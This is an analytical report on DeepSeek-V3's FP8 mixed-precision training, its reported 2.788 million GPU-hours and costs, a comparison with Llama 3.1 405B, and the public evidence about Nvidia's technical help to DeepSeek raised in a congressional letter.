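The limited precision is a design choice. PyTorch's engineers explain that more precise adders take up more chip area and use more power. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on getting exact results from such hardware, notes that Nvidia's instruction manual describes the precision of these sums on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, only as between 16-bit and 32-bit.

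### Moving the sums every 128 products

DeepSeek had the tensor cores add only 128 products at a time. It then moved each partial sum to the H800's ordinary arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, which added it to a running total with full 32-bit precision. In the example above, 128 products of 1 give a partial sum of 128, which fits into 14 bits, and the total rises correctly from 16,384 to 16,512. An inner dimension of 4,096 requires 32 such transfers.

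The interval between transfers matches the group size, so each partial sum covers exactly one group of activations, and the CUDA cores can correct for the scales when they receive it. Without the transfers, scales that change along the sum would be hard to apply, because standard FP8 multiplication does not support them.

The transfers take time, but an H800 can usually keep two groups of threads working on a multiplication at once, so one moves its partial sums while the other uses the tensor cores. In DeepSeek's experiments, 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision considerably without slowing the calculation much. But the company described the method as a compromise that only partly solves the problem.

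Fine-grained scaling also reduces the gain in speed. Nvidia later measured its own FP8 routines for Hopper chips, including ones with DeepSeek's group sizes, and found them at most 1.75 times as fast as BF16 for large matrices. In H100 tests discussed on the web page *Low precision training*, DeepSeek's recipe gave the smallest speedup of the FP8 methods compared, because the chip has no hardware for fine-grained scales. These tests used Nvidia's software rather than DeepSeek's, so they do not show how much time FP8 saved in training V3, but the saving was probably well under half.

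### What stayed in higher precision

Nvidia's manual describes V3 as the first open-source large language model "trained entirely in FP8 precision", which is an exaggeration. After testing which parts were sensitive, DeepSeek kept several of them in 16 or 32 bits:

- the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers into predictions
- the router that chooses the experts
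- the normalisation steps, which keep activations at a similar size
- the core attention calculation

Most of these take little computation compared with the large matrix multiplications. DeepSeek also kept the master weights and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits. A training step often changes a weight by a tiny fraction, and an 8-bit weight would round back to its old value. 16 bits were enough for the optimizer's two running averages, which determine the size of each change.

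DeepSeek stored one set of activations, the outputs of attention, in their own 12-bit format, with five bits for the exponent and six for the mantissa. These outputs are the input to the next matrix multiplication, but the backward pass through attention also uses them and is sensitive to errors.

Zhao and colleagues describe an attempt to compress the experts' 16-bit results before they were sent back, using a logarithmic format that spaces values by ratio instead of by fixed steps. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version of this format trained more accurately than either FP8 variant. DeepSeek did not adopt it, because converting the numbers could have added 50 to 100 percent to communication overhead.

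### The tests against 16-bit training

Before using the method for V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Model size | Training tokens | Difference in loss from BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| about 16 billion parameters | 1.33 trillion | below 0.25 percent |
| about 230 billion parameters | about 0.9 trillion | below 0.25 percent |

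If the BF16 model had a loss of 2, for example, the FP8 model's loss would differ by less than 0.005. DeepSeek considers this difference well within the random variation between training runs.

The tests are good evidence that the method works at a substantial scale, since the larger model had about a third of V3's parameters. But they used only 9 and 6 percent as many tokens as V3's 14.8 trillion, so they might have missed a small error that builds up slowly. DeepSeek did not train a full 16-bit V3 for comparison, which would have cost roughly as much as V3 or more. Zhao and colleagues explain that the company tested each technique thoroughly on small models, made a few adjustments at large scale and then combined everything in one final run. That run had no unrecoverable loss spikes, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version.

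Another experiment showed that training could fail when numbers were grouped too coarsely. Grouping activations by token creates extra work because the backward pass also reads the matrices by column. The software must convert the stored values back, transpose them and scale them again in groups of 128×1. Square blocks would avoid this, since a block contains the same numbers in either direction. DeepSeek therefore tried 128×128 blocks for the multiplication that passes gradients from each layer to the one before it. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged (its loss rose out of control).

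DeepSeek hypothesizes that this happens because some tokens have far larger gradients than others. A square block combines 128 tokens under one scale, so a token with large gradients can make the values of the other 127 inaccurate. These errors then pass from layer to layer. Training succeeded when each group of values within a token had its own scale, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

### Nvidia's public code

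DeepSeek cites CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library for matrix multiplication, for the idea of moving partial sums to the CUDA cores. The technique had been public for more than a year. Nvidia's *Changelog* (2025) lists FP8 routines for Hopper under version 3.2.0, dated 3 August 2023. They have an optional fast mode that is less accurate because "intermediate results will not periodically be promoted to a higher precision". The normal mode therefore already did what DeepSeek needed. *DeepSeek-R1 and FP8 Mixed-Precision Training*, an article by GPU programming specialists at Colfax Research, confirms that this mode is the default in CUTLASS for these chips.

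CUTLASS did not yet offer everything V3 required. Colfax Research notes that DeepSeek had to write its own routine, later published as DeepGEMM, to combine the transfers with fine-grained scales. Nvidia added block scaling for Hopper to CUTLASS in version 3.7.0, on 11 January 2025, weeks after the V3 report appeared. Work on the feature may well have started earlier. The changelog does not show who asked for it, and other customers were also training in FP8.

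Nvidia's later software borrowed from DeepSeek. Nvidia's *Release Notes Release 2.3* for Transformer Engine, its library for training in low precision, list a scaling method for Hopper "as used in the Deepseek v3 paper". Nvidia's manual describes the method as "inspired by" V3's. Nvidia also tuned a CUTLASS example to match the performance of DeepSeek's implementation. Nvidia could have done all of this from DeepSeek's publications alone.

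The V3 report also criticizes Nvidia, citing its Transformer Engine as an example of software that leaves the imprecise sums switched on by default, "severely constraining the training accuracy". But cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix calculations, leaves this fast, imprecise mode off by default, according to a passage from its manual that a user quotes in the PyTorch forum thread *What does the `use_fast_accum` option do in `torch._scaled_mm`*.

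None of this shows whether Nvidia's engineers helped with FP8. DeepSeek could have discovered the 14-bit limit itself with ordinary test programs, as PyTorch's engineers and the Leeds researchers did, and found the remedy in public code. Zhao and colleagues credit "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams", both at DeepSeek. But a company in contact with Nvidia could also have learned about the limit or the library from its engineers and then cited the public source, as is normal in a technical paper. Public criticism doesn't rule out help either, since customers who receive support also complain. Neither of the two phrases Moolenaar quotes from Nvidia's records mentions FP8.

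### What DeepSeek asked of chip makers

At the end of the V3 report's account of the training system, DeepSeek asked makers of AI hardware for separate communication hardware and four changes to how chips calculate. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, met two of those four requests and part of a third.

| Request in December 2024 | Later Nvidia products | Date |
|---|---|---|
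| More precise sums for FP8 products | B200 keeps 25 fractional bits instead of 13 | Measured in December 2025 |
| Fine-grained scales inside the tensor cores | Blackwell applies one scale to every 32 values | CUTLASS support on 25 January 2025 |
| Conversion to FP8 while data move from memory | In part: cuBLAS 12.9 can calculate scales for its results without another pass over the data | By June 2025 |
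| Direct reading of transposed matrices | Unclear | None |

Khattak and Mikaitis measured the more precise sums, but Nvidia does not seem to guarantee the gain. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* points out that Nvidia's manual gives no precision for these sums on the B200.

Blackwell's built-in scaling, called MXFP8, uses smaller groups than DeepSeek's and allows only powers of two as scales. Transformer Engine 2.0 made it the default for Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes Release 2.0*. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* describes tests in which engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on B200 chips up to 41 percent faster by combining this format with DeepSeek's communication kernels.

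Nvidia's manual mentions only Hopper as needing a rearranged copy in memory for transposed matrices, which suggests that Blackwell does not need one. But software still has to scale the rows and columns separately, because their groups contain different numbers.

DeepSeek's published requests cannot have caused the improvements in Blackwell. Nvidia had announced the fine-grained scaling before the V3 report came out, as the report mentions, and CUTLASS supported the finished chips a month after it. Chip design takes years, so Nvidia must also have settled the precision of the sums before the report. The request for separate communication hardware was still open in 2025, when Zhao and colleagues repeated it.

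## What the 2.788 million GPU-hours count, December 2024

Moolenaar also quotes this line from Nvidia's records: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which breaks the total down by stage. The total covers only the final training run. That run was short for a model of V3's quality, mainly because V3 uses few of its parameters for each token.

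### The stages of training

Pre-training, in which V3 learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 96 percent of the hours. DeepSeek then extended the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once, from 4,096 tokens to about 32,000 and then to about 128,000. In post-training, the company trained V3 on example answers and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it produces good answers.

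| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 days | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days | $5,576,000 |

The hours and costs are DeepSeek's. The times assume that the whole cluster worked on every stage, which DeepSeek states only for pre-training.

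The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training probably don't include training the model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. That model came from the R1 series, whose models reason at length before answering. DeepSeek later reported that the published R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of V3's own training.

### Checks on the hours

DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours. This shows only that the figures are consistent, since DeepSeek may well have calculated the total this way.

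Zhao and colleagues give a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, which leads to nearly the same result, 54.3 days or 2.67 million GPU-hours. If that is the speed of uninterrupted training, the reported total includes almost no time lost to breakdowns.

Both of these checks use DeepSeek's own data, so Nvidia's later tests with V3 are better evidence. Nvidia's engineers reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip on H100s. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.91 million GPU-hours, 9 percent more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training.

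*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute to estimate that a model like V3 needs 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the scaling laws, the known relations between a model's size, its training data and its performance. The estimate's agreement with the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours is weaker than it appears, because it assumes 20 training tokens for each of V3's 671 billion parameters, a rule of thumb that researchers worked out for models that don't use a mixture of experts.

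DeepSeek published V3 but not its training text, so outsiders can count the model's parameters but can't confirm how many tokens it was trained on. Twice as many tokens would have taken about twice as many GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how much AI progress depends on computing power, mentions that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. The checks show that the hours are plausible for the model and the amount of text DeepSeek describes.

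### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek got this sum by multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It trained V3 on its own cluster, so the result estimates what the run would have cost a customer renting the chips. The estimate depends heavily on that price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts its 2.5 million hours at $2.9 million, or about $1.16 an hour.

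The V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design to measure the effect. These experiments can be large. In the bigger of DeepSeek's two comparisons of FP8 with 16-bit training, the model had about 230 billion parameters. If it used 21 billion of them per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, the FP8 and 16-bit runs together needed about 7 percent as much computation as V3. The total also excludes failed trials, such as the smaller model whose training diverged.

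Two months' rental comes to about $2,700 per chip, a small part of what the equipment costs to buy. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's network design costs $4,390 per GPU. At that price, the network alone would cost about $9 million, more than DeepSeek's figure for the whole training run. That figure also excludes staff salaries and the cost of collecting the training text.

Estimates of V3's actual cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Even $20 million would be more than $7 per reported GPU-hour. The higher estimates must therefore include more than the final run, or assume that it took longer than DeepSeek reported. They do not contradict the $5.576 million, which DeepSeek never presented as its total spending.

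Like DeepSeek's figure, assessments of language models' environmental impact tend to exclude research and count only the final training run, according to *Machine Learning Research*, an AI news page from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

For assessing export controls, the GPU-hours are more informative than the dollar figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

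### The cost of R1

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, in January 2025. It first gave an estimate of R1's training cost that September, in an article in the journal Nature, as Reuters reported on CTV News. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 an hour:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
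|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, which matches the hours in the table. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed these chips were delivered before the export restrictions took effect.

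Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 for R1 came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. The two models together took 2.94 million GPU-hours, 5 percent of them for R1. The R1 figure, like V3's, excludes preparatory work, including experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

R1's total is plausible compared with that of another Chinese reasoning model. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, released in 2025, took about 258,000 H800-hours and cost $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

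The 2.788 million GPU-hours cover only V3's training, but Moolenaar, in his letter for the House Select Committee on China, cites them as part of the evidence that Nvidia's support improved R1.

### Why Llama 3.1 took eleven times as long

After the quotation, Moolenaar adds that the figure is less than US developers "typically require for frontier-scale models", but he cites no number for comparison. The best available comparison from 2024 is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July, five months before V3. Meta reports that its training took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about eleven times V3's total, on H100s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as the H800.

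Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule: 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model multiplies and adds once per parameter in the forward pass, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four more. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to mixture-of-experts models by counting only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. For the two models this gives:

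- **DeepSeek-V3:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The second result agrees with the figure in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each chip's average speed is the number of operations divided by the GPU-hours and by 3,600 seconds per hour. The table uses only V3's pre-training hours because V3 trained on the 14.8 trillion tokens during that stage.

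| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's chips did almost exactly as much work per second as Meta's. Nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours comes from V3 having fewer active parameters.

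Meta could have built a sparse model too, but the Llama Team writes that it chose a dense design, in which every token uses all the parameters, to make training as stable as possible. Part of the gap therefore comes from Meta's cautious choice rather than from anything unusual about how DeepSeek ran its chips.

### How far the comparison holds

The speeds were equal, but the number formats were different. Meta trained Llama in 16-bit numbers, and 341 trillion operations per second is about a third of an H100's maximum in that format. DeepSeek used FP8, which doubles the maximum, so its chips fell further short of it. This is unsurprising given how much V3's chips had to communicate, and FP8 helped DeepSeek make up for that disadvantage.

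The rule also leaves out part of the attention calculation. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, for sequences of 4,096 tokens. By these figures, V3's chips averaged 386 trillion operations per second, 12 percent more than the 344 trillion that Llama's averaged. Llama still needed almost ten times as much computation per token, so the conclusion hardly changes.

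The two companies also counted different things, and adjusting for this favours Meta. While training was running, Meta's chips each reached 380 to 430 trillion operations per second. The average over all 30.84 million hours is lower, probably because that total includes interruptions and some post-training. The Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected, and reports that just over 90 percent of the time was spent on useful training. DeepSeek's total appears to include few such losses. If both companies had counted only uninterrupted training, Meta's chips would have been about as fast as DeepSeek's or slightly faster.

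Given these results, any technical help could directly explain only part of the gap. Without any overlap between communication and computation, pre-training might have taken twice as many GPU-hours, or 5.3 million, about a sixth of Llama's total. Even if DeepSeek had also done without FP8 and its other measures, and the run had taken three times as many GPU-hours, it would have used 8 million, roughly a quarter of Llama's total.

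However, this calculation assumes that DeepSeek would have trained the same model anyway. The co-design made a model as sparse as V3 practical on H800s. Without it, DeepSeek might have chosen a smaller model or one with more active parameters. Engineering help with communication could therefore have mattered more than the chips' average speed suggests, although DeepSeek had already published similar sparse models in early 2024.

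GPU-hours also do not measure how good a model is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes Llama 3.1 405B as performing comparably to V3 or worse, even though it used far more computation. The paper attributes this partly to V3's attention method, mixture-of-experts design and use of low-precision numbers. The choice of training text may also have contributed, but neither company published its data, so the effect of the text is hard to separate from that of the design.

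### American models then and since

The comparison with Llama can't be extended to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3's main competitors in late 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish GPU-hours for them. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was roughly on their level. It scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 87.2 for GPT-4o and 88.3 for Claude. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, V3 solved 42.0 percent, GPT-4o 38.8 and Claude 50.8.

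The figures available for closed models are mostly rough estimates in dollars. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at between $50 million and $100 million. At $2 an hour, that would buy 25 to 50 million GPU-hours, or 9 to 18 times V3's total. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and it is unclear which costs the estimate includes, so it is a poor guide to what a new model of similar quality required by the end of 2024. Scientific American likewise gives only the "tens of millions of dollars" that people believe rival models cost.

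Moolenaar's comparison is therefore probably right for 2024, but there is too little public evidence to establish what American developers "typically" needed. "Frontier-scale" is also a loose description, because V3 was near the frontier in performance but its training took less than a tenth of the computation Meta had used for Llama.

By January 2026, when Moolenaar wrote his letter, a GPU-hour total like V3's was no longer unusual for an openly published model. The table compares V3 with later models, using GPU-hours from *Buy versus Build an LLM* and operations from *ÜberWeb*. The operations for V3 and Apertus are calculated using the same rule.

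| Model | Developer | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba (China) | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | – | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | 2025 | 5 billion | – | 2.1 million (H100) | – |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss universities | 2025 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million (H200) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
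| Trinity Large | Arcee AI (US) | 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | – | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Gpt-oss took fewer GPU-hours to train than V3, and Trinity Large took about 40 percent as many operations. Both are mixture-of-experts models with even fewer active parameters than V3. Apertus, a dense model, took about twice as many GPU-hours as V3 on roughly the same number of tokens. Qwen3-8B has less than a quarter of V3's active parameters but took half as many operations, because Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text.

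None of these later models was trained on the scale of the largest runs of its time. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 28 hours.

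## What is known of Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, June 2024 to May 2025

Apart from Moolenaar's letter and the press reports based on it, no known public source shows Nvidia's engineers helping DeepSeek design or train V3. Many sources show the engineers working on DeepSeek's models after V3's release, mostly so that others could run the models on Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 after about eight weeks of training, so training must have begun by early November. Nvidia would have had to give any advice on the design before then, but it could also have helped with slow or faulty code during the run.

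### What developer support consists of

Chip makers help the programmers who use their chips, because customers are more likely to buy a chip that runs their software well. The table arranges this help, known as developer support, by how closely the chip maker's engineers work with the customer.

| Kind of support | What the customer gets | Example for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public libraries and manuals | Code and instructions that anyone can download | CUTLASS's method for more precise FP8 sums |
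| Answers and bug fixes | Explanations of how the chip behaves, corrections to libraries and drivers | Confirmation that FP8 sums keep only 14 bits |
| Joint tuning of kernels | Engineers who measure the customer's code and rewrite slow parts | Less interference between communication and calculation |
| Advice on the model's design | Suggestions for the model's size and structure | A limit of four nodes per token |

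DeepSeek cites CUTLASS for the first example, and the other three are hypothetical. Closer support is not always more valuable, since a short answer about an undocumented chip limit could save a customer weeks of testing.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2024, one of the company's engineering directors gave a public talk on training language models in Chinese. Nvidia listed 8-bit training among the topics but graded the talk as introductory (Nvidia, 2024), so DeepSeek's engineers are unlikely to have learned much from it.

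Nvidia's staff also worked directly with Chinese companies. In Nvidia's *AI 驱动汽车科技创新发展* (2024) ("AI drives innovation in automotive technology"), a session from the same conference, Nvidia's technical managers and two specialists from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto presented the past year's work for Nvidia's partners in the car industry. Technical help for a Chinese customer was therefore not unusual in early 2024. This makes similar help for DeepSeek plausible, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek received any.

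### Who the "technology development personnel" might be

In the letter for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar attributes the help to Nvidia's "technology development personnel". The phrase resembles the name of Nvidia's Developer Technology (DevTech) team, whose engineers work with software developers to tune their code. If Moolenaar means this team, the help probably included joint work on kernels.

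No public source confirms that inference. Moolenaar does not put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may be his own description of engineers from any part of Nvidia. He also calls the support both "extensive" and "standard," so it is unclear how closely the company worked with DeepSeek.

In the V3 report, the quoted words about "co-design" describe DeepSeek's own work. If they described Nvidia's role, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) suggests, they would point to advice on the model itself. The article relies on Moolenaar's letter, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

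### Credits in the V3 report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes HAI-LLM, the framework that organised V3's training, as "crafted by our engineers from the ground up". InfoQ (2025) also identifies the framework as HAI-LLM. DeepSeek therefore did not simply adapt Nvidia's own training framework, Megatron Core. But HAI-LLM still depended on Nvidia's compiler and drivers, and DeepSeek could have written the framework itself and still had help with individual kernels.

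In the report's "Contributions and Acknowledgments" appendix, DeepSeek listed only its own staff, grouped into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and thanked no other company. Asterisks marked the names of people who had since left the team.

DeepSeek credits outside companies on its software pages. It named the chip maker AMD as a collaborator when it released V3. In May 2025 it credited engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent with a "huge speedup" of its communication library, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open-source framework DeepEP* (2025). But the appendix to the V3 report names neither AMD nor Nvidia's engineers. The appendix seems to list only DeepSeek's own staff, so the absence of Nvidia's engineers is weak evidence that they did not help.

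The Nvidia tools that DeepSeek cites were all public. Besides CUTLASS, they include Transformer Engine, whose code DeepSeek last consulted on 19 November 2024 according to its reference list, and IBGDA, which Nvidia described in a 2022 article. IBGDA lets a GPU start transfers over InfiniBand without going through the server's main processor, and DeepSeek used it to reduce delays when running V3. Nvidia's contribution, as documented by these citations, belongs in the first row of the table above, which covers libraries and manuals open to everyone.

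DeepSeek also had experience with co-design before V3. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of the approach behind Fire-Flyer AI-HPC, an earlier low-cost computing system. DeepSeek's engineers could therefore plausibly have done the work without Nvidia, although experienced customers also use developer support and often benefit more from it.

### Contact around V3's release

The earliest public sign of possible contact is in DeepSeek's instructions for running V3, which it published with the model on the sharing site Hugging Face. In a January 2025 version, DeepSeek writes that it had "partnered with open-source communities and hardware vendors" to provide several ways to run the model.

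DeepSeek names Nvidia's competitor AMD as one of these partners and reports that V3 worked on AMD's chips from the first day, so AMD's engineers had probably worked with the model before its release. DeepSeek does not describe working with Nvidia in the same terms, but it recommends TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, and links to a special version for V3. Nvidia may have been another of the unnamed "hardware vendors", or its engineers may have written this version from the published model.

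Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM could not yet run V3 in FP8, the format in which DeepSeek had published the model, although SGLang, LMDeploy and vLLM already could. This delay is weak evidence about V3's training. If Nvidia's engineers had spent months with DeepSeek on FP8 training, one might expect Nvidia's software to have been among the first to support the result, but a company as large as Nvidia could easily have had separate teams for training and for running models.

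### Why running a model differs from training it

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference, or running the finished model, uses them without changing them. Work on inference therefore cannot improve a model that already exists or reduce the GPU-hours its training took.

Running the model for users also takes different engineering from training it. According to the V3 report, DeepSeek runs the model on H800s in two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt (prefilling), then generate the answer token by token (decoding). The table compares decoding with training.

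| | Training V3 | Decoding with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs working together | 2,048 | at least 320 |
| GPUs that share a layer's experts | 64 | 320 |
| Tensor parallelism | none | four GPUs, for attention |
| Calculation | forward and backward passes | forward passes only |
| Main difficulty with the experts | communication between nodes | reading parameters from memory |

During decoding, each GPU holds a single expert. The routed experts occupy 256 GPUs, and the other 64 hold the shared expert and extra copies of heavily used experts. An expert usually receives no more than 256 tokens at a time, so the GPU spends longer loading the expert's parameters than calculating with them.

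Users also notice how quickly each token appears, which hardly matters in training. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 can generate at most 67 tokens per second on InfiniBand. Two batches of tokens take turns communicating and calculating, and each needs 121 microseconds of communication per layer. Together they need 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds per token over 61 layers.

Some improvements help only with training a model or only with running it. V3 was trained to predict two tokens at a time, and 85 to 90 percent of its predictions for the second token are good enough to use. This lets the finished model generate text 1.8 times as fast, but it saved no GPU-hours in training.

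Training and inference do overlap. DeepSeek moves tokens between experts in the same way during prefilling as during training, so a faster communication kernel can serve both. Reinforcement learning also includes inference, because the model has to generate answers before the software can reward them. Nvidia's work on running DeepSeek's models came too late to make V3 cheaper to train, but it could therefore have done so for a later model.

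### The NIM package for R1

Moolenaar also writes that Nvidia proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM". A NIM is a container that packages a model with the other software it needs to run on Nvidia's chips, so a company does not have to assemble the parts itself. Nvidia supports the package, which makes it attractive to businesses.

Nvidia carried out this plan in public. By February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, it had made a NIM package for the model available on its website, and in March it was advertising the package on a conference page. Nvidia did not need DeepSeek's technical help for this, because anyone could download R1's parameters.

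Much of the work for V3 also applied to R1. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1*, a public guide from April 2025, explains that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in their parameter values. TensorRT-LLM therefore runs both with the same code, and users only have to change the model's name in the commands.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to promote R1, because a popular open model gives companies a reason to buy chips to run it on, whoever developed it. At GTC on 18 March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented new products that he said could make R1 run much faster. Chen interprets this as a message that the AI industry could not do without Nvidia, in the South China Morning Post article *Nvidia unveils new AI products*.

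The NIM benefited DeepSeek by making R1 easier for businesses to adopt, as Moolenaar argues. But it was a way of distributing a finished model, so it is not evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek with training on H800s.

### The experiment in writing kernels

Nvidia's engineers also used R1 for their own work. Nvidia's February 2025 article *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes an experiment in which they had the model write attention kernels.

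Attention is a good test because its computation grows with the square of the text's length, and an inefficient kernel can run out of memory. Attention also has many variants, and writing a fast kernel for each takes even experienced programmers a long time.

In the article's sample task, the kernel has to account for the distance between two tokens by adding the difference between their positions to the attention score. The prompt also specifies a factor of 1.44269504. Attention uses powers of e, but GPUs calculate powers of 2 faster, and multiplying the exponent by this factor converts a power of e into a power of 2.

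Models like R1 often make mistakes in such code on the first attempt, such as mixing the syntax of different programming languages. Nvidia's engineers therefore gave the model repeated attempts:

1. An engineer wrote the first prompt, and R1 generated a kernel.
2. A checking program, running on an H100, analysed the kernel and wrote a new prompt based on what it found.
3. R1 wrote another version, and the cycle continued for a fixed time. Fifteen minutes was enough to produce an improved attention kernel.

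The engineers tested the method on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems from Stanford University. Level 1 problems are single operations, and Level 2 problems combine several. The method produced numerically correct kernels for all Level 1 problems and 96 percent of Level 2 problems. Given more than ten minutes per problem, it solved most of the 100 Level 1 problems.

These percentages measure only whether a kernel gives the right result, not how fast it runs. Nvidia reports that some of the kernels were better than optimised ones written by skilled engineers, but that the method needed more work to give good results consistently on a wider range of problems.

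In this case Nvidia was using DeepSeek's R1 model for its own work. It could run the experiment with the published version, and nothing in the article suggests that DeepSeek took part. Better kernels for Nvidia's chips could eventually benefit every customer, including DeepSeek, but they could not have helped develop V3 and R1, which were already finished.

Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's "own materials" as describing the use of R1 for "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming". The article describes its aim in almost the same words, so the quotation probably comes from the article or a related document.

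### DeepSeek's open libraries

In February 2025 DeepSeek began to publish code that it used in its online service. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* announces the releases, and three of the libraries contain kernels for models like V3:

- **FlashMLA** calculates attention while the model generates text.
- **DeepEP** contains the communication kernels, with high-capacity versions for training and prefilling and others with short delays for decoding.
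- **DeepGEMM** contains the FP8 matrix multiplication, both for experts and for ordinary layers.

FlashMLA is designed for V3's compressed record of earlier tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, this record uses about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. In *FlashMLA*, Li (2025) names two public sources of inspiration, Nvidia's CUTLASS and the attention software FlashAttention. Jiashi Li, the page's listed author, is also listed among DeepSeek's engineers in the V3 report.

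Other companies soon improved the libraries. Tencent's engineers found that DeepEP did not use the full capacity of dual-port network cards and that the server's main processor caused delays. TechNode reports that their changes made DeepEP 30 percent faster on InfiniBand and twice as fast on RoCE, a comparable technology for Ethernet networks. Nvidia makes InfiniBand equipment as well as GPUs, so if its engineers had thoroughly tuned this code with DeepSeek, Tencent might have had less to improve. But the gain may depend on Tencent's network cards, and the published code may differ from what DeepSeek used to train V3.

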